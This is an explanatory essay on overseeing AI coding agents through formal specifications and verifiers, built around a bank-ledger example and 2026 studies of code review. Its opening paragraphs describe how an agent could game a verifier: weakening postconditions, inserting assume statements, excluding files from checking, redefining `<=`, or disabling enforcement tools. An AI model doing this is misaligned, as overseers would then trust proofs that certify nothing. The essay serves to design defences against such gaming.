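*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) distinguishes two dishonest ways to pass a verifier. A model can change what has to be proved, by weakening a postcondition or strengthening a precondition, or it can assume a fact that it should have proved. For the ledger, an agent could delete the line `ensures total == sum(balances)` from the contract for `close`, or keep the line and add a statement telling the verifier to assume it. With access to the settings, it could also exclude the file from checking. An agent could make any of these edits without bad intent, because each is a quick way to get the success message it is working towards.

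The overseer's copy of the specification, the checker and its settings must therefore be somewhere the agent can't write. Ye and colleagues do this in their Lean benchmark by restoring everything outside the regions marked for the agent before grading. They also reject any proof that depends on an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones. Some tricks get past both defences. For example, a file can give `<=` a trivial new meaning that takes priority over the usual one, which makes any specification that uses `<=` provable whatever the code does. Ye and colleagues need a further filter to catch these tricks. A team that protects the ledger's contracts must also protect the meaning of `sum`.

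Philipp freezes each specification after a person has reviewed it for intent and other agents have searched it for counterexamples. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report a conflict, with evidence, but can't edit the file. A separate agent then repeats every check from a clean copy. However, the enforcing tools run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Running the final check on a machine that the agent can't reach would remove this weakness.

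Freezing protects a specification from tampering, but as Philipp says, a team can freeze a wrong one. A permanent freeze also wouldn't suit the ledger, because many legitimate edits need a new contract. The overseer needs a way to tell which changes to the specification deserve attention.

### Review by type of change

A program can do the first sorting. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that breaks a specification into its grammatical parts and computes a short fingerprint from them. If the fingerprints before and after an edit match, the specification is unchanged. For a changed contract, the verifier can test whether the new version still guarantees everything the old one did, using the implications described earlier for contracts. The remaining work then depends on the type of change:

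| Change | What a machine decides | What a person must read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body only | Whether the new body meets the unchanged specification | Nothing, for the properties specified; speed and secrecy need separate checks |
| Contract made more generous | Whether the new contract implies the old one and the body meets it | The changed line: should the ledger accept this input, or commit to this guarantee? |
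| Contract made more demanding or less informative | Whether every verified caller still passes, including callers from parallel edits | The changed line, the reason for it, and the effect on unverified callers |
| Frame condition widened | Whether every verified caller still passes with fewer facts to rely on | Whether the procedure should change that data at all |
| Invariant changed or removed | Whether the remaining invariants are admissible and the code preserves them | The old and new invariants in full, and the reason for the change |
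| Assumption added | Whether the assumption is on an approved list | Whether it is true, and how anyone would notice if it stopped being true |

An edit that fits several rows of the table needs all the reading listed in those rows. A new procedure has no earlier contract to compare with, so someone should read its whole contract if people or unverified code will rely on it.

An overseer should be especially suspicious when an agent removes an invariant, because the verifier then has less to prove. If no other proof used the invariant, every check will still pass. An automated check can detect the removal, but it can't determine whether the bank still needs the rule.

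A project can't simply ban assumptions, either. According to *TLA-Verus* (2026), Verus lets programmers declare facts without proof because some facts about hardware, libraries and the environment lie outside the verified code. Philipp addresses this with a trust manifest, a file that lists each unproved assumption and each unchecked tool with a justification. A program compares the manifest with the code and fails the build if the code contains an unlisted assumption. Reviewers can then spot a new assumption as a new line in a short file.

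Much of the specification doesn't need a human reader. In the xv6 project, a person needs to read only the top-level theorem about what the system can print and the definitions it uses. The contracts between kernel functions help prove that theorem, and the proof would fail if one of them were too weak. An overseer of the ledger can likewise ignore the contract of a helper procedure that only verified code calls. *Intent Formalization* (2026) adds that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions, which makes review manageable.

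### Four ways to satisfy the verifier

Suppose the corrected `close` is already in use when the bank adds the invariant that every standing order must refer to an open account. The verifier now rejects `close`, and an agent gets the job of fixing it. Changing the body alone can't work, because the contract requires the account to go and the frame condition allows changes only to the balances and the total. The agent has to propose a change to the specification, and at least four would make the verifier accept the result:

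| The agent's change | Type | Question for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the account's orders, and add the orders to the `modifies` clause | Frame condition widened | Should closing an account cancel its orders automatically? |
| Require that no order refers to the account | Contract made more demanding | What should staff see when the program refuses to close an account? |
| Let orders refer to any account that is open or used to be open | Invariant changed | Would this have prevented the payment to Cal? |
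| Assume that no order refers to the account | Assumption added | Is this true? |

The first two are proper repairs, and the choice between them depends on the bank's policy. The other two bring back the original fault, in which a standing order reopens Cal's account a month after it closed. All four pass the verifier, so its report alone doesn't distinguish the repairs from the faults. An overseer can tell them apart by also reading the changed lines of the specification.

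The second repair passes the new requirement from caller to caller until it reaches the code that handles staff requests. That code has to check for orders while the program runs and respond sensibly if it finds one. A person's time is better spent reviewing that behaviour than the lines of `close` that subtract Cal's balance, which the proof already covers.

### PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a tool that organises review in roughly this way. GitHub's research group built it with Microsoft Research and published it in November 2026 as a prototype. The name stands for proof-driven development. The work goes through these stages:

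1. A planning agent reads the code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask.
2. The agent records the answers in an "intent artifact", a document in plain language. One example of an entry is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." It also records what the team will have to take on trust.
3. Two reviewers must approve the document.
4. The parts that can be stated formally become contracts in Verus. If these contradict one another, the conflict goes back to the team as a decision.
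5. A coding agent writes the program, and Verus checks it against the contracts. Tests cover the parts that a proof can't reach, such as an outside cryptography library.
6. A language model looks for gaps between what the team approved and what the checks cover, and the coding agent gets the gaps to fix.
7. At the merge, people read a receipt instead of every line of code. Each result states whether it rests on a proof or on tests.

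The designers warn against letting a model write its own specification unsupervised, because of the weak postconditions described in the previous section. They call the result "vibe verification".

The fourth stage most needs an overseer's attention. People approve an English sentence, but Verus checks a formal clause, which can be weaker. The rule about admin tokens is itself incomplete, since a program that never issues a token would satisfy it. A careful team would add that admins can get tokens when they log in.

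There is little evidence yet on how well the tool works. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of Microsoft Research's announcement, reports a trial on a demonstration shop's login code. In that trial, Verus exposed existing bugs and the developer reviewed only the intent. GitHub Next's diagram shows people spending more time on planning and much less on review, but according to its caption, the proportions are illustrative, not measured.

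### Evidence files for claims that no machine can check

Suppose the bank decides that closing an account should cancel its standing orders, and that the closing screen must warn customers about this prominently. A verifier can check the first requirement but not the second, because nobody can define "prominently" mathematically.

Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes a method for requirements like this. Matsakis, a designer of the Rust language who works at Amazon, lets an agent judge whether the program meets the requirement, but makes it leave a record. In an experimental tool called Habeas Codicem, the agent writes an evidence file for each requirement. For the bank's warning, the file might contain:

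```text
requirement: the closing screen warns prominently that standing orders will stop
inputs:      closing_screen.html, styles.css, test_closing_warning
rationale:   the warning is directly above the button, in the largest type on the page
```

An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the listed inputs haven't changed since the agent wrote it. If a programmer has labelled a function or test as part of the requirement, the file must list it. When someone edits `styles.css`, the check fails, and an agent must review the warning again and renew the judgement. The check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but no program can check the rationale.

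Later reviewers can also examine the files. Other agents can reread old rationales even when no input has changed, and a better model may find what an earlier one missed. Matsakis calls this a correctness ratchet. The tool instructs agents to ask a person before changing a requirement.

The method has the same weakness as an agent with limited context. If another team adds a second screen for closing accounts that shows no warning, the check still passes, because the original agent couldn't list a file that didn't exist yet and none of the recorded inputs has changed. Rereading old files might catch this if the reviewing agent also searches for new screens, but not if it only reconsiders the listed files. A broader input, such as the list of all code that calls `close`, would force a new review whenever someone adds a caller.

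### How much people review now

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged. It reached the target ten months later, and by then about 90% of proposed changes were labeled as written by AI.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
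| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Changes per reviewer | 1× | 2.0× |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of proposed changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

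Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The human review that the company replaced may have found few serious faults, and the AI reviewers may have caught some of what people used to catch.

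But the revert rate would probably miss the faults that matter most here. After someone merges the faulty `close`, nothing crashes, and weeks may pass before anyone questions the average balance in a report. Whoever finds the cause will probably correct `close` instead of reverting it, because staff now use it. The leftover standing order doesn't cause a payment for a month, after the two-week window has ended. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. They add that the AI label may favour safer changes, and that a growing number of changes dilutes the share of reverts.

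Studies of open-source projects also find little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. For many changes, then, reading the specification would replace a quick approval rather than a careful reading of the code.

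### Most code has no specification

Review by type of change works only if a specification exists to compare. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) notes that formal specifications are scarce in real software because they take time and expertise to write and are easy to get wrong. Matsakis says people won't bother with a proof that is more trouble than the mistake it prevents.

*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a program that lets only one computer at a time hold a lock. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, released it without reading any of its implementation. The specification states the properties that must hold, the assumptions, the protocol and the expected behaviour of the underlying databases. Agents did the rest in about a day, using proofs, simulations and deliberate mutations to confirm that the checks could fail. Brooker spent about three hours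 on the program and expects it to have fewer bugs than any other code from a 30-year career, but wouldn't demand this approach for most business logic, the category that includes the ledger.

The objection is largely right about complete specifications, but a partial specification can still protect a program, and it can start with a single rule. Eisele added the rule that stock never becomes negative to the checks that run after every change, so the next agent encounters it even if that agent never reads the conversation that produced the code. The ledger's first rule could be that the total matches the balances, since every report depends on it.

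A verified ledger can also sit inside an unverified program, as long as its balances are private and no other code changes them through a loophole such as reflection. Because the calling code is unverified, it may not meet the preconditions of the ledger's procedures, so the procedures must check those preconditions at run time and refuse calls that fail. Everything outside the ledger still needs tests, structural rules and ordinary review.

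### Approving a specification without understanding it

A contract is shorter than the code it describes, but it can be harder to read. Reviewers who approve code without comment may do the same with a contract's logic, even if the tool requires two approvals.

Careful reading finds errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 benchmark specifications. The reviewers and later proof attempts together found 14 specification errors. Reviewers alone found nine, and in all nine a theorem had already been proved against the wrong statement. Proof attempts alone found two that had passed review, and both methods found the other three. These figures exclude errors that neither method found, and the reviewers were checking a benchmark rather than changes that colleagues wanted to merge.

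Experts can also miss requirements when they write specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured this. An agent could later have removed that behaviour and still passed every proof, and a bank using such a system might then have counted one deposit twice.

*DafnyCert* also suggests a way to help reviewers who can't read logic. It classes a specification as strong if it allows at most one result for each input, and as weak if it allows two results for some input. A tool could show the reviewer both results. For the contract that let `close` delete every account, one would leave Ana and Ben with their money and the other would be an empty ledger. Anyone at the bank can see that the second is wrong and that the contract needs another line. Reviewers still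 need judgement, because a search that may return any matching position is weak by this definition but perfectly acceptable, and a contract that requires the total to stay at 100 can be strong but wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that part stops until they can. They propose this for research at AI companies, but an audit of a specification could be much shorter. The auditor could ask whoever approved the contract for `close` what will happen to Cal's standing order next month.
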